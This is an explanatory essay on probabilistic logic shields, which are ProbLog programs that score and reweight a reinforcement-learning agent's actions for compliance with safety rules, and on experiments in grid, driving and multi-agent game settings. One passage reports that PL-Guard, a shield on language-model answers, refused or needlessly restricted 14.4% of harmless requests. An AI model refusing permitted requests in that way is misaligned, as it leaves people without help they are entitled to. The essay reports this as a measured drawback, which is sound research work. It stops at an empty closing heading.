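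In the last world the alarm is silent because no rule makes it go off. ProbLog treats a statement as false unless the rules make it true, and this affects how a designer should write a specification. A case the designer forgets counts as a violation if the rules define "safe", but as acceptable if they define "unsafe" and treat everything else as safe.

The independence of the facts is also an assumption. If the same glare can cause errors in two cameras, those errors are not independent, and the designer has to add a fact for the glare and rules that connect it to both readings.

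An agent's possible actions are not independent either, because it takes exactly one. With separate facts for hunting the stag (0.3) and taking a hare (0.7), the agent would do both in 21% of cases and neither in another 21%. ProbLog therefore has annotated disjunctions, such as

```
0.3::act(stag); 0.7::act(hare).
```

At most one of the alternatives is true. *A Table-Based Representation for Probabilistic Logic* (2021) points out that none may be true if their probabilities add up to less than 1, so a policy's probabilities must add up to exactly 1. The notation is only a convenience, because independent facts and rules can express the same thing, as *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) explains. Here, one fact with probability 0.3 would be enough, with one rule that the agent hunts the stag if the fact is true and another that it takes a hare if not.

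### A program that checks a policy

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, build their checking programs from three parts: the agent's policy, an uncertain description of the current state, and rules that define "safe". For a norm that requires the agent to hunt the stag if its partner is ready and to take a hare otherwise, the program could be:

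```
0.3::act(stag); 0.7::act(hare).
0.8::ready.
safe :- act(stag), ready.
safe :- act(hare), \+ready.
```

It has four possible worlds.

| Action | Partner | Probability | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| stag | ready | 0.24 | yes |
| stag | not ready | 0.06 | no |
| hare | ready | 0.56 | no |
| hare | not ready | 0.14 | yes |

The policy's compliance, the probability that it satisfies the norm at this step, is 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38. The program also gives the compliance of each action. The agent hunts the stag in worlds with a total probability of 0.30, and safe worlds make up 0.24 of that, so hunting the stag has a compliance of 0.24/0.30 = 0.8. For hunting the hare, it is 0.14/0.70 = 0.2.

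Rules can be uncertain too. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a car has an obstacle in front of it with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

In this system, one neural network supplies the action probabilities and another estimates the probabilities of obstacles from an image. The designer writes only the rules, which must cover whatever matters for safety. Unlike shields built from temporal-logic formulae, the program does not need a full model of how the environment changes.

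### From checking to steering

A query does not change the agent's behaviour, but a designer can use the result for an audit or have another component act on it. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses ProbLog to check a language model's answers. A language model estimates the probability that each of 16 statements, such as "the request is harmful", is true of a request and a draft answer. The rules turn these estimates into a probability for each kind of violation. If any kind of unsafe answer has a probability above 0.5, the system instructs the model to refuse the request or rewrite the answer.

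They tested PL-Guard on 200 unsafe and 250 harmless prompts. It reduced the share of unsafe prompts that received harmful help from 22.0% to 0.5%, compared with 6.0% when a language model judged the drafts directly. But it also refused or needlessly restricted 14.4% of the harmless requests, compared with 5.2% for the language-model judge.

The threshold applies to the most probable single rule. If ten rules each had a probability of 0.1 and depended on separate facts, at least one would hold with probability 0.65, just as two possible causes make the alarm more likely than either alone. Using only the most probable rule keeps a detailed policy from flagging an answer because many rules each have a low probability. The drawback is that if the estimates are right and independent, the chance that at least one rule holds is higher than the probability being checked.

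Steering changes the policy itself. The program discards every world in which "safe" is false and computes how often each action occurs in the rest. If π is the original policy, the new one is

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s),

where P(safe | s, a) is the compliance of action a and P_π(safe | s) that of the policy. Yang and colleagues call a component that does this a probabilistic logic shield. In the example, the probability of hunting the stag rises from 0.3 to 0.24/0.38 = 0.63, and that of taking a hare falls from 0.7 to 0.37.

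The new policy's compliance is 0.63 × 0.8 + 0.37 × 0.2 = 0.58. It is below 1 even though only safe worlds are left, because the partner is ready in only 63% of those worlds and the agent cannot change that through its own policy. When the agent acts, the partner is still ready with probability 0.8.

A shield of this kind can therefore leave a very risky action available. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Debot, Venturato et al., 2025) gives an example from a dungeon game in which the agent must not step into lava.

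| Direction | Chance of lava | Original policy | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| right | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| up | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| down | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.56 |

Compliance rises from 0.36 to 0.80, but the agent still goes right, where there is almost certainly lava, about one time in five. It never goes up, even though up is perfectly safe, because the original policy gave that action zero probability and multiplying zero by anything gives zero.

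The formula works with any policy, so a designer can add a shield to an agent trained without one, or change the rules later without retraining. The software of Debot and colleagues allows this.

### How much reweighting helps

Reweighting can never lower a policy's compliance at the current step, as measured by the program. To see why, write c(a) for the compliance of action a, and m for the policy's compliance, so that m = Σ π(a)c(a). After reweighting, compliance is

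m⁺ = Σ π⁺(a)c(a) = Σ π(a)c(a)² / m.

The sum on the right is the average of c² under the original policy. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so this sum equals m² + Var(c). Dividing by m gives

m⁺ = m + Var(c)/m.

A variance is never negative, so m⁺ is at least m. Yang and colleagues instead prove this using Jensen's inequality, a general result about convex functions. The identity also gives the size of the gain. In the stag example, the average of c² is 0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.22 and the variance is 0.22 − 0.38² = 0.0756. The gain is 0.0756/0.38, or about 0.20, which raises compliance from 0.38 to 0.58.

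Reweighting once does not usually achieve the highest possible compliance. An agent that always hunted the stag would comply with probability 0.8. Applying the formula a second time would bring compliance to 0.72, and further repetitions would bring it ever closer to 0.8. Chatterji and Acar's definition of safe learning requires "maximally satisfying" the specifications, so most of the progress towards that maximum has to come from training.

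The result also depends on the program's estimates. Suppose the camera is wrong and the partner is ready only 10% of the time. The original policy then complies with probability 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66. The shield still uses the estimate of 0.8, so it shifts the policy towards the stag, and the true probability of compliance falls to 0.39.

### When reweighting changes nothing

Chatterji and Acar extend the inequality to several agents, each with its own shield. Shielding does not lower any agent's compliance with its own shield in any state, so the joint policy is at least as safe as it was without the shields. They also claim that the joint policy is strictly safer if any agent's original policy has compliance below 1 in some reachable state.

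This stronger claim is false. Suppose the partner is ready with probability 0.5. Hunting the stag and taking a hare then both have a compliance of 0.5, and so does every mixture of them. The variance is zero and reweighting returns the original policy, which breaks the norm half the time. The proof assumes that the shield shifts probability towards safer actions, but here neither action is safer.

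The claim also fails when the partner is ready with probability 0.8 and the agent always takes hares. The agent's compliance stays at 0.2, because reweighting leaves the probability of choosing the stag at zero. If every action a policy uses has zero probability of complying, the formula divides by zero and does not define a policy.

A probabilistic shield raises compliance in a state if the policy's compliance there is above zero and the actions the policy uses differ in compliance. With perfect observations, every action scores either 0 or 1, so the policy must use both compliant and non-compliant actions for compliance to rise. If conflicting duties leave an agent with no compliant action, a probabilistic shield helps no more than one that blocks actions.

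### Training through the shield

A policy-gradient method represents the policy as a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. It runs the policy, then changes θ to make the actions that led to high returns more probable. A shield that rejects actions can interfere with this, because the agent's actions come from the shielded policy but the learning algorithm updates θ as if they had come directly from the network. The algorithm can then settle on a suboptimal policy.

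Yang and colleagues avoid the mismatch with a method called probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG), which updates the shielded policy. This is possible because ProbLog's answers consist of sums and products of probabilities, so a program can calculate how they change with θ. Averaged over runs, the update follows

Σₜ [Ψₜ ∇ log π⁺(aₜ | sₜ) + α ∇ log P_π⁺(safe | sₜ)].

Here Ψₜ is an estimate of the return, ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ, and α is a weight that the designer chooses. (The published formula has a minus sign before α. The accompanying text describes a loss that is smallest when compliance is highest, which requires the plus sign.)

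The first term makes rewarding actions more probable. On its own, it could reinforce a rule-breaking action that an uncertain shield allowed and that earned a high reward. The term with α counteracts this by raising compliance. It also lets the agent learn from actions it has not tried, because the program computes the compliance of every available action.

Yang and colleagues prove that PLPG converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect in every state. In that case, the shielded policy always complies as long as the network gives some compliant action a positive probability. The term with α then vanishes, leaving an ordinary policy gradient. The proof relies on the standard theorem for policy gradient methods, which for neural networks guarantees only a policy that no small change to the parameters would improve.

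Q-learning methods do not learn a policy directly. They estimate Q(s, a), the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Chatterji and Acar add shields to such methods in probabilistic logic temporal difference learning (PLTD), which minimises the average of

(r + γX − Q(s, a))² − α log P_π⁺(safe | s).

The squared term measures how far the estimate is from the reward r plus the discounted value X of the next state. X is the Q-value of either the best next action or the one the agent takes, depending on the version. The other term penalises low compliance.

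Chatterji and Acar prove that PLTD converges to the best policy that never breaks the rules, under these conditions:

- The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and γ is below 1.
- Observations are perfect, so every action's compliance is 0 or 1.
- A table stores a separate value for every state and action.
- The agent takes only compliant actions and tries each of them infinitely often in every state, while its policy gradually settles.
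- The sizes of the updates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

Under these conditions the penalty is always log 1 = 0, so the proof is essentially the one for ordinary Q-learning with fewer actions. When X is the value of the best next action, that action must also be chosen from the compliant ones. The proof includes this restriction, but the published formula omits it. Without it, a forbidden action that the agent never tries could keep a high initial value and lead the agent to overestimate the value of states where that action is available.

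Convergence is an open question for neural networks. The theorem also assumes a fixed environment, so it doesn't apply to the games Chatterji and Acar designed the method for, in which several agents learn at once.

### Tests with a single agent

Yang and colleagues tested PLPG in three environments, with two versions of each. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a 15-by-15 grid and must avoid stationary fires. In Pacman, moving ghosts replace the fires. In Car Racing, a car must follow a track without driving on the grass. Yang and colleagues trained each agent for 600,000 steps and repeated every test with five random seeds.

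They compared PLPG with unshielded PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and with a shield that rejects unsafe actions. The table gives the cumulative violations during training. Each row has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Environment | PPO | Rejection, perfect sensors | PLPG, perfect sensors | Rejection, noisy sensors | PLPG, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
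| Stars, reliable moves | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, unreliable moves | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

PLPG had fewer violations than PPO in every setting, and fewer than the rejection shield in all but the simplest version of Stars, where both had almost none. A variant of the rejection shield that occasionally accepted any action matched PLPG in one setting with noisy sensors and did worse in the other five. Returns were mostly similar, although PLPG's was lower than PPO's on the smoother track with perfect sensors (0.62 against 0.77).

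Even with perfect sensors, the agents were not completely safe. In Car Racing, the rejection shield led to more violations than having no shield, because the agent relied on the shield's sensors, which detected grass but not the car's momentum. PLPG agents could occasionally take actions classified as unsafe by the program, and learned from the results.

Even the noisy sensors were more than 99% accurate, so the tests provide little evidence about really poor sensors. The weight α, which sets the penalty for violations, must be chosen carefully because raising it can increase violations. In the simpler version of Stars with noisy sensors, raising α from 1 to 5 increased the violation score from 0.01 to 0.50 and cut the return from 0.74 to 0.17.

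Chatterji and Acar tested both methods, PLPG and PLTD, on a single agent that balances a pole on a moving cart and should keep the cart in the middle half of the screen. Without a shield, PPO reached an average compliance of about 0.88, while PLPG was close to 1 within ten training episodes. PLTD did not differ significantly from ordinary Q-learning, which already generally scored above 0.9. They attribute the contrast to PLTD passing on the safety information only through its penalty.

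The rule in this test applies only when the cart has entered a forbidden area and then moves further out, so the cart can score 1 without having stayed in the middle. The program also uses the cart's distance from the centre as the probability of a fact, so that moving outwards becomes gradually less "safe". That number measures how bad the cart's position is, not the chance of anything happening. A designer can use ProbLog this way, but "compliance" is then no longer a frequency that anyone could check by counting violations.

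### One step and a whole run

All these scores apply to a single step. If an agent complies with probability 0.95 at each of 200 steps, independently, the probability that it complies at every step is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. To raise that probability to 0.99, the agent would have to comply with probability of about 0.99995 at each step.

The independence matters because an agent that complies perfectly in 95% of runs and never in the rest also has an average compliance of 0.95 per step, but completes 95% of its runs without a violation. With that average, the probability of a fully compliant run could be anything from 0 to 0.95. An evaluation should therefore report the share of runs with no violation as well as the average per step.

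Reweighting can even make whole runs less compliant. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, give the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light and then has too little distance to stop when it turns red. Suppose that accelerating is certain to comply now but leaves only a 10% chance of complying at the next step. Braking has a 90% chance of complying now, because another car is close behind, and the next step is then certain to comply. A policy that chooses between them at random complies at both steps with probability

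0.5 × 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.50.

A one-step shield slightly raises the probability of accelerating, to 0.526. The probability of complying at the first step rises from 0.950 to 0.953, as the inequality guarantees, but the probability of complying at both steps falls to 0.48.

### The cost of looking ahead

A program can look further ahead if it contains rules about what may happen next. Yang and colleagues wrote one for Pacman that covers two steps. It assumes that the agent moves once and then stands still, while a ghost may move to any neighbouring cell. A crash at either step makes the action unsafe. Looking two steps ahead requires sensors for more distant cells, and each additional sensor doubles the number of possible worlds.

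ProbLog does not have to go through all these worlds each time. It first compiles the program into a circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications that gives the probability of the query for any input values. The compilation can take very long in the worst case, but it has to happen only once. Evaluating the circuit then takes time proportional to its size. Yang and colleagues report how these costs grow with the number of steps:

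| Steps covered | Sensors needed | Size of the circuit | Seconds to compile | Seconds to evaluate | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 4 | 116 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| two | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| three | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| four | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 | 27.39 | – |

Looking two steps ahead instead of one prevented many violations, and a third step helped somewhat less. At four steps, the circuit was 45 times as large as at three, and Yang and colleagues give no results for an agent trained with it. The method would be far from practical for a car that needs ten steps to stop.

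Ascari and colleagues let the agent learn the long-term risk instead of calculating it. Their agent chooses between options, which are courses of action that last several steps, such as driving to the next junction. An option's compliance is the product of the compliance at each step, averaged over the ways the option might unfold. For example, a five-step option with a compliance of 0.95 at each step scores 0.77. The shield then reweights options by the same formula it would use for single actions.

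To learn the scores, the agent keeps an estimate V(s, o) for each state s and option o. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

c × [β + (1 − β) × V(s′, o)],

where c is the compliance of the action it has just taken, s′ is the new state, and β is the probability that the option ends there. The value of c comes from the one-step program, so the agent needs neither a model of the environment nor a larger circuit.

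They tested this in a simulated city, with perfect sensors and ten random seeds. On one map the agent had to avoid pedestrians, but at each step it had a 0.3 probability of repeating its previous move, whatever action it chose. Compared with a one-step probabilistic shield, the option shield reduced violations by 98% if the agent had learned the estimates beforehand, and by 75% if it learned them during training. Agents that used the same options but relied on penalties for violations also did much worse, so the improvement did not come from the options alone.

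The method does not look beyond the end of the current option, so a safe drive to the next junction can still end somewhere with no safe way to continue. A designer must also supply suitable options. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses a shield that provably keeps exploration safe and still permits the best safe policy. It does this by calculating long-term safety costs for every state, which again requires knowing how the environment behaves.

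### Keeping track of a temporal formula

Looking ahead does not help with a rule that depends on the past. Suppose that once the partner has hunted the stag, the agent must do so within three rounds. A program that sees only the present cannot tell whether this duty is in force or how much time is left. The automaton for the formula holds exactly this information, so a designer can add its current state to the program as a fact. If the agent is 90% sure that this is the last round allowed, and otherwise has one more, the program needs these lines:

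```
0.9::left(1); 0.1::left(2).
unsafe :- left(1), act(hare).
safe :- \+unsafe.
```

Taking a hare now has a compliance of 0.1, and hunting the stag has a compliance of 1. The policy that hunts the stag with probability 0.3 and takes a hare with probability 0.7 has a compliance of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37.

The probabilities of the automaton's states need updating after every observation. *NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) shows how to compute these updates exactly. Its example is the rule that if a driver is tired or the road is blocked, the car must not be going fast at the next step. The automaton for this rule starts in the first of three states: "free", "must be slow" and "violated".

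A neural network first estimates a probability of 0.8 that the driver is tired and 0.3 that the road is blocked. The probability that neither is true is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the automaton is in "free" with probability 0.14 and in "must be slow" with probability 0.86. At the next step, the network estimates a probability of 0.3 that the car is going fast. The probability of a violation is therefore 0.86 × 0.3 = 0.258, and the sequence satisfies the rule with probability 0.742.

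In general, the new probability of each state is the sum, over all the old states, of the old state's probability times the probability of the transition from it to the new state. Manginas and colleagues prove that this gives the same answer as adding up the probabilities of every possible history, as long as the estimates at different times are independent. Each update takes the same amount of computation however long the run has lasted, so 200 steps take 200 small updates and the circuit does not grow. The calculation also gives the probability that the whole run so far has complied, which averaging the scores for single steps does not.

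It is better to update the automaton outside the logic program than to compile its states and transitions into one circuit. According to *Time to Reason* (2026), compiling both together can be inefficient for large automata, whereas NeSyA compiles only the transition conditions. *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models* (2024) similarly attributes earlier systems' trouble with long sequences to their failure to exploit this step-by-step structure.

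NeSyA classifies recorded sequences and does not control an agent. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a finite automaton to track temporal-logic safety objectives in a shield, but that shield is not a ProbLog program. Ascari and colleagues use a ProbLog program as a shield, but its rules concern only the agent's next move. Combining the two ideas would require both feeding the automaton's state into the program and learning long-term scores for each combination of automaton state and environment state. In the grid version of the Stag Hunt, an agent with three steps left to reach a stag four steps away can no longer meet its deadline, but a one-step program with the rules above would not register a violation until the last of those steps.

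## Experiments with probabilistic logic shields in games

A learning agent in a game adapts to the other players, unlike the pole in a cart-balancing task. In *Think Smart, Act SMARL!*, an early version of their conference paper, Chatterji and Acar (2024) tested probabilistic logic shields in four games: the plain Stag Hunt, the Centipede game, the extended public goods game and the Stag Hunt on a grid. The conference version added groups of up to five agents.

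Each agent learned independently, usually with the policy-gradient algorithm PPO, and each shielded agent had its own ProbLog program. Most of the results are averages over five training runs with different random seeds, although the captions for the grid game's training curves list only three.

Agents may score well with a shield because its rule leaves them no alternative, or because they have learned something the rule did not require. The games differ greatly in this respect.

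### Never take a hare

In the plain Stag Hunt, agents without shields earned an average of 1.99 a round, which means they almost always took hares. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if the other agent does so more than 60% of the time. A new network chooses between the two actions roughly at random, so both agents start below that threshold and learn to take hares.

With a shield that classifies taking a hare as unsafe, the average rose to 5.00, the highest payoff in the game. But this rule gives hunting the stag a compliance of 1 and taking a hare a compliance of 0. The reweighting formula therefore turns any positive probability p of hunting the stag into p/p = 1, so two untrained agents would score 5 in their first round.

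The networks probably learn nothing about which action to choose. The policy-gradient update makes rewarding actions more probable after shielding, but the shield already sets the probability of hunting the stag to 1, whatever the network's output. The penalty for low compliance is always zero, so it doesn't train the networks either. If the designer removed the shield after training, the networks would still choose roughly at random and would presumably drift towards hares, as the unshielded agents did. Hunting the stag together is stable without enforcement among agents who already have that strategy, but these agents would not have learned it.

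A softer rule would be a better test of whether a shield can teach agents to cooperate. Suppose taking a hare had a compliance of 0.5 instead of 0. The shield would then raise the probability of hunting the stag from 1/2 to 2/3, which is above the threshold. With such a partner, hunting the stag earns an average of 3 and taking a hare 2.67, so the rewards would lead both agents to choose the stag more often. The designer could remove the shield once the networks chose the stag more than 60% of the time on their own.

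### Never stop

In the Centipede game, two agents take turns choosing whether to continue or stop. The pot starts at 1 and grows by 2 each time an agent continues. An agent that stops the game gets half the pot plus 1, and the other gets half the pot minus 1. The game lasts at most 50 steps, and each agent has one turn per step. If neither agent stops, they share the final pot of 201 equally.

Unshielded PPO agents earned 42 on average, while agents with a shield against stopping earned 100.5, which is half the final pot. This rule also leaves only one action. Some unshielded agents learned to finish the game within 500 episodes, and Chatterji and Acar thought the rest would probably do so with more training. The average would be about 42 if two in five runs finished the game and the other three stopped near the start.

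The shield solves an exploration problem, most clearly for agents that use Q-learning. At first these agents choose at random, so both continue in only a quarter of steps, and the chance of reaching the end is 0.25⁵⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹. They get a small, reliable reward for stopping early and never discover the large one at the end. With the shield, they reach the end in every episode and can learn how much it is worth. Unlike the policy-gradient agents, they might therefore still continue if the designer removed the shield.

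Chatterji and Acar describe stopping at once as the equilibrium of this game. The usual argument is that if the agent with the last turn gains by stopping, the other agent should stop one turn earlier, and so on back to the first turn. But with the payoffs in their paper, the last agent gains nothing by stopping.

| Turn | Pot | Payoff for stopping | Payoff to the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 195 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
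| 99 | 197 | 99.5 | 97.5 |
| 100 | 199 | 100.5 | 98.5 |
| Nobody stops | 201 | – | 100.5 each |

At turn 100, the agent gets 100.5 whether it stops or continues. If it will continue, both agents do better to continue at every earlier turn, because stopping before turn 100 yields less than 100.5. Always continuing is therefore also an equilibrium, and remains one after any history of play, even if later rewards are discounted by 1% a step, as in the experiments. If the agent at turn 100 will stop, the usual argument applies and the first agent should stop at once. A pot that grew by slightly less than 2 would break the tie in favour of stopping.

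### The shield for the mixed equilibrium

Chatterji and Acar designed another shield for the Stag Hunt to keep agents at the mixed equilibrium, in which each hunts the stag 60% of the time. It uses an agent's last 50 actions as a stand-in for its policy. Let h be the share of those actions in which the agent hunted the stag. Two sensors measure how far the agent is from the target:

- stag gap = |0.6 − h|;
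- hare gap = |0.4 − (1 − h)|.

With shortened names, the rules are:

```
unsafe :- act(stag), stag_gap.
unsafe :- act(hare), hare_gap.
safe :- \+unsafe.
```

The program treats each gap as the probability that the corresponding action is unsafe. Agents with this shield earned 2.57 a round, close to the 2.6 expected at the mixed equilibrium.

The printed rule does not account for this result. Since 0.4 − (1 − h) equals h − 0.6, the two gaps are always the same size. If an agent has hunted the stag only 20% of the time, both gaps are 0.4 and both actions have a compliance of 0.6. Reweighting multiplies each probability by 0.6 and then divides it by 0.6, so the policy does not change. The penalty during training has no effect either, because compliance is 0.6 whatever the agent does.

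The start of training may be an exception if the program divides by 50 before the agent has taken 50 actions. The first readings would then be 0.6 for the stag gap and 0.4 for the hare gap, which would push the agent towards hares and away from the target.

Chatterji and Acar's released code may contain a different formula. A signed gap would work, because it would make an action unsafe only if the agent had used it too often. The stag gap would be max(0, h − 0.6), and the hare gap would be max(0, 0.6 − h). The next table compares the two rules for an agent that has hunted the stag 20% of the time and whose network still gives the stag a probability of 0.2.

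| | Printed rule | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance of hunting the stag | 0.6 | 1 |
| Compliance of taking a hare | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Probability of the stag after shielding | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The signed rule moves the agent towards hunting the stag, but only part of the way. If the network kept giving the stag a probability of 0.2, the agent would hunt it about 27% of the time. Any further increase would have to come from training, where the penalty with a signed gap would at least push the agent towards the stag.

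The average reward is also weak evidence of a 60/40 mix. If the agents always hunted the stag in one training run and always took hares in the other four, the average would also be (5 + 4 × 2)/5 = 2.6. The share of stag choices would distinguish the two cases, since it would be 60% with the mix and 20% without it. Chatterji and Acar report that both the rewards and the choices indicate a mixed strategy, though with high variability.

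Even a working version would control only how often an agent hunts the stag, not whether it randomises. If two agents both hunted the stag for three rounds, then hares for two, and repeated this pattern, they would meet the target exactly. They would earn 3.8 a round, well above the 2.6 they would earn in the mixed equilibrium.

### Following the average multiplier

In the extended public goods game, the multiplier f changes from round to round. The shield keeps a running estimate of the average of f. It treats keeping the coins as unsafe if the estimate is at least 1, and contributing them as unsafe if the estimate is below 1.

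The disfavoured action is more unsafe the closer the current f is to the estimated average. The action's compliance is 0 when f equals that average, 0.68 when f is one standard deviation away and 0.95 when f is two away. The agents therefore have a real choice when f is unusual.

Chatterji and Acar found that unshielded agents learned to do what was best for themselves in each round, while shielded agents mostly followed the average. The table shows the average rewards that two agents with two coins each would earn under different ways of playing. These figures follow from the rules of the game and are not experimental results.

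| Average f | Action the shield favours | Both always take that action | Each does what is best for itself in each round | Both do what is best for the pair in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | keep | 2.00 | 2.19 | 2.40 |
| 1.5 | contribute | 3.00 | 3.01 | 3.40 |
| 2.5 | contribute | 5.00 | 4.78 | 5.06 |
| 5.0 | contribute | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The experiments fit this pattern. Shielded agents earned less than unshielded ones when the average f was 0.5, because they passed up the rare rounds in which contributing was profitable. At the other averages, they earned at least as much. At an average of 2.5, the shield helped by making agents contribute in rounds where f was between 1 and 2, when each would otherwise have kept its coins at the other's expense.

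When f averaged 1, the shielded agents contributed about half the time and still earned more than the unshielded ones. Agents that contributed at random in half the rounds would earn only 2, compared with 2.48 for agents that each did what was best for themselves. The shielded agents therefore probably contributed mainly when f was high, which the rule did not require. This is better evidence of learning than a perfect score under a rule that allows only one action.

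Chatterji and Acar say that the shield guides agents to the equilibrium of the average game, but this is not true when the average is 1.5, since each agent would then do better to keep its coins. The shield's threshold of 1 is where contributions start to benefit the group, not the contributor.

In a version with five players, Chatterji and Acar shielded anywhere from none of the agents to all five. The fall in the mean reward at an average f of 0.5, mentioned earlier, follows from the rules of the game. If each agent has two coins and k of them contribute, the mean reward is

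2 + 2k(f − 1)/5,

which falls from 2 to 1 as k goes from 0 to 5. With f at 1.5, it would rise from 2 to 3, but a lone contributor would get only 0.6 while the other four got 2.6 each. A shield on one agent gives the others no reason to contribute, because with five players an agent gains from its own contribution only when f is above 5.

### Weak and strong shields on the grid

Agents have more to learn in the grid version of the Stag Hunt. An episode lasts 200 steps. Each agent gets a reward of 10 if both attack the stag together, loses 2 if it attacks the stag alone, and gets 2 for a plant. Unshielded agents ended up going for plants instead of the stag.

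The weak shield has one rule, which requires the agents to move towards the stag when both are near it. The strong shield adds rules that require each agent to approach the stag and wait for its partner. In training, agents with the weak shield earned an average of 68, and agents with the strong shield earned 387.

The strong shield itself accounts for much of the larger figure. An agent that chose at random among the moves it permits would still walk to the stag, wait there and attack when its partner arrived. The agent would have to learn only details, such as which of two equally short routes passes a plant.

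The weak shield's smaller gain is more informative. In the early version of the paper, agents with this shield made about 14 successful joint hunts per episode by the end of training and harvested about as many plants as before. They had learned to go to the stag although no rule required it. The likely reason is that, under the rule, an agent beside the stag no longer risked having a partner who was also there walk away.

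Those 14 hunts would earn each agent 140, so the average of 68 presumably also reflects failed hunts and earlier episodes with fewer successes. Failed hunts became more common over time under the weak shield, which does not stop an agent from attacking alone.

More surprisingly, agents with the strong shield failed about as often, even though one of its rules requires an agent to wait for its partner. The rules may be responsible if "near" includes diagonal positions. If one agent were directly beside the stag and the other diagonal to it, both would have to move towards it. The first would reach it immediately, but the second would need another step, so the first would attack alone and lose 2. Counting only the four directly adjacent positions as "near" would prevent this.

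Chatterji and Acar also ran the grid game with two to five agents. The number of joint actions rises from 25 to 3,125, but the number of shields rises only from two to five, because each agent has its own.

### When only one agent has a shield

Chatterji and Acar also gave the strong shield to only one of the two agents on the grid. They compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the agents share | Result compared with two unshielded agents |
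|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | nothing | more joint hunts, but similar rewards because of more failed hunts |
| Shared critic | the network that estimates future rewards | much the same as with separate networks |
| Shared policy | that network and the one that chooses actions | far more joint hunts and higher rewards, but large differences between runs |

With separate networks, the shielded agent can influence the unshielded agent only through its actions in the game. It keeps going to the stag, so its partner has more chances of a successful hunt. It also behaves more predictably, which reduces non-stationarity. The unshielded agent learns to respond to this behaviour, as Ben does in the plain Stag Hunt once he knows that Ann will hunt the stag.

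When the agents share a policy, they choose actions with the same network, and the shield then reweights the choices of one of them. Updates from the shielded agent's experience also change how the unshielded agent acts. The unshielded agent may therefore hunt more because of these updates, whether or not hunting is a good response to its partner. Only a designer who trains both agents can use this effect, so a company that shields its own robots cannot use it to change another company's robots.

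Exactly what passes through the shared network is unclear. The strong shield's sensor values are all 0 or 1, so the update as printed changes the balance among the permitted actions but does not directly make forbidden ones less likely. The unshielded agent learns from rewards alone. Chatterji and Acar suggest that the large differences between runs may come from a conflict between the two agents' updates, and they call for further analysis.

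A designer could test whether the trained unshielded agent had learned to respond to its partner or had only inherited a habit of hunting the stag. The test would pair the agent with a new partner that only harvests plants and let it continue learning with its own copy of the network. If the agent had learned to respond, it should soon give up on the stag, provided it could see that the new partner never went near the stag, whereas an agent with only the inherited habit would keep hunting at first and be penalised for the failed attempts.

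All three arrangements led to fewer joint hunts and lower rewards than shielding both agents. None had clearly finished learning after 500 episodes, so the final differences could be larger or smaller.

### Does a shield select an equilibrium?

Chatterji and Acar describe shields as a way to select an equilibrium. Equilibrium selection is the problem of determining which of several equilibria agents will reach. The Stag Hunt is a standard example. According to *Starting the solver at some equilibrium* in the sgamesolver documentation, mutual stag hunting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and mutual hare-taking, the cautious option, is the risk-dominant one.

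The label fits only if the behaviour promoted by the shield is an equilibrium of the game without the shield.

| Game | Behaviour the shield promotes | Is it an equilibrium without the shield? |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, no hares | both always hunt the stag | yes |
| Stag Hunt, 60/40 target | both hunt the stag 60% of the time | yes if they randomise independently, but it is unstable |
| Centipede | both always continue | yes, but only because of the tie on the last turn |
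| Public goods, average f of 0.5 | both keep their coins | in the average game, but not in rounds where f is above 2 |
| Public goods, average f of 1.5 | both contribute | no |
| Public goods, average f of 2.5 or 5 | both contribute | in the average game, but not in rounds where f is below 2 |

"Selection" also suggests that the agents could have reached another outcome. In the plain Stag Hunt, the first shield removes every other outcome, so the designer has already made the selection. The term fits the weak shield on the grid better, since the agents there could have kept harvesting plants and mostly avoided the situation in which the shield's rule applies.

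The distinction affects how long a designer must keep the shield in place. If the agents have reached a stable equilibrium through their own learning, the designer may need the shield only during training.

### Limits and later work

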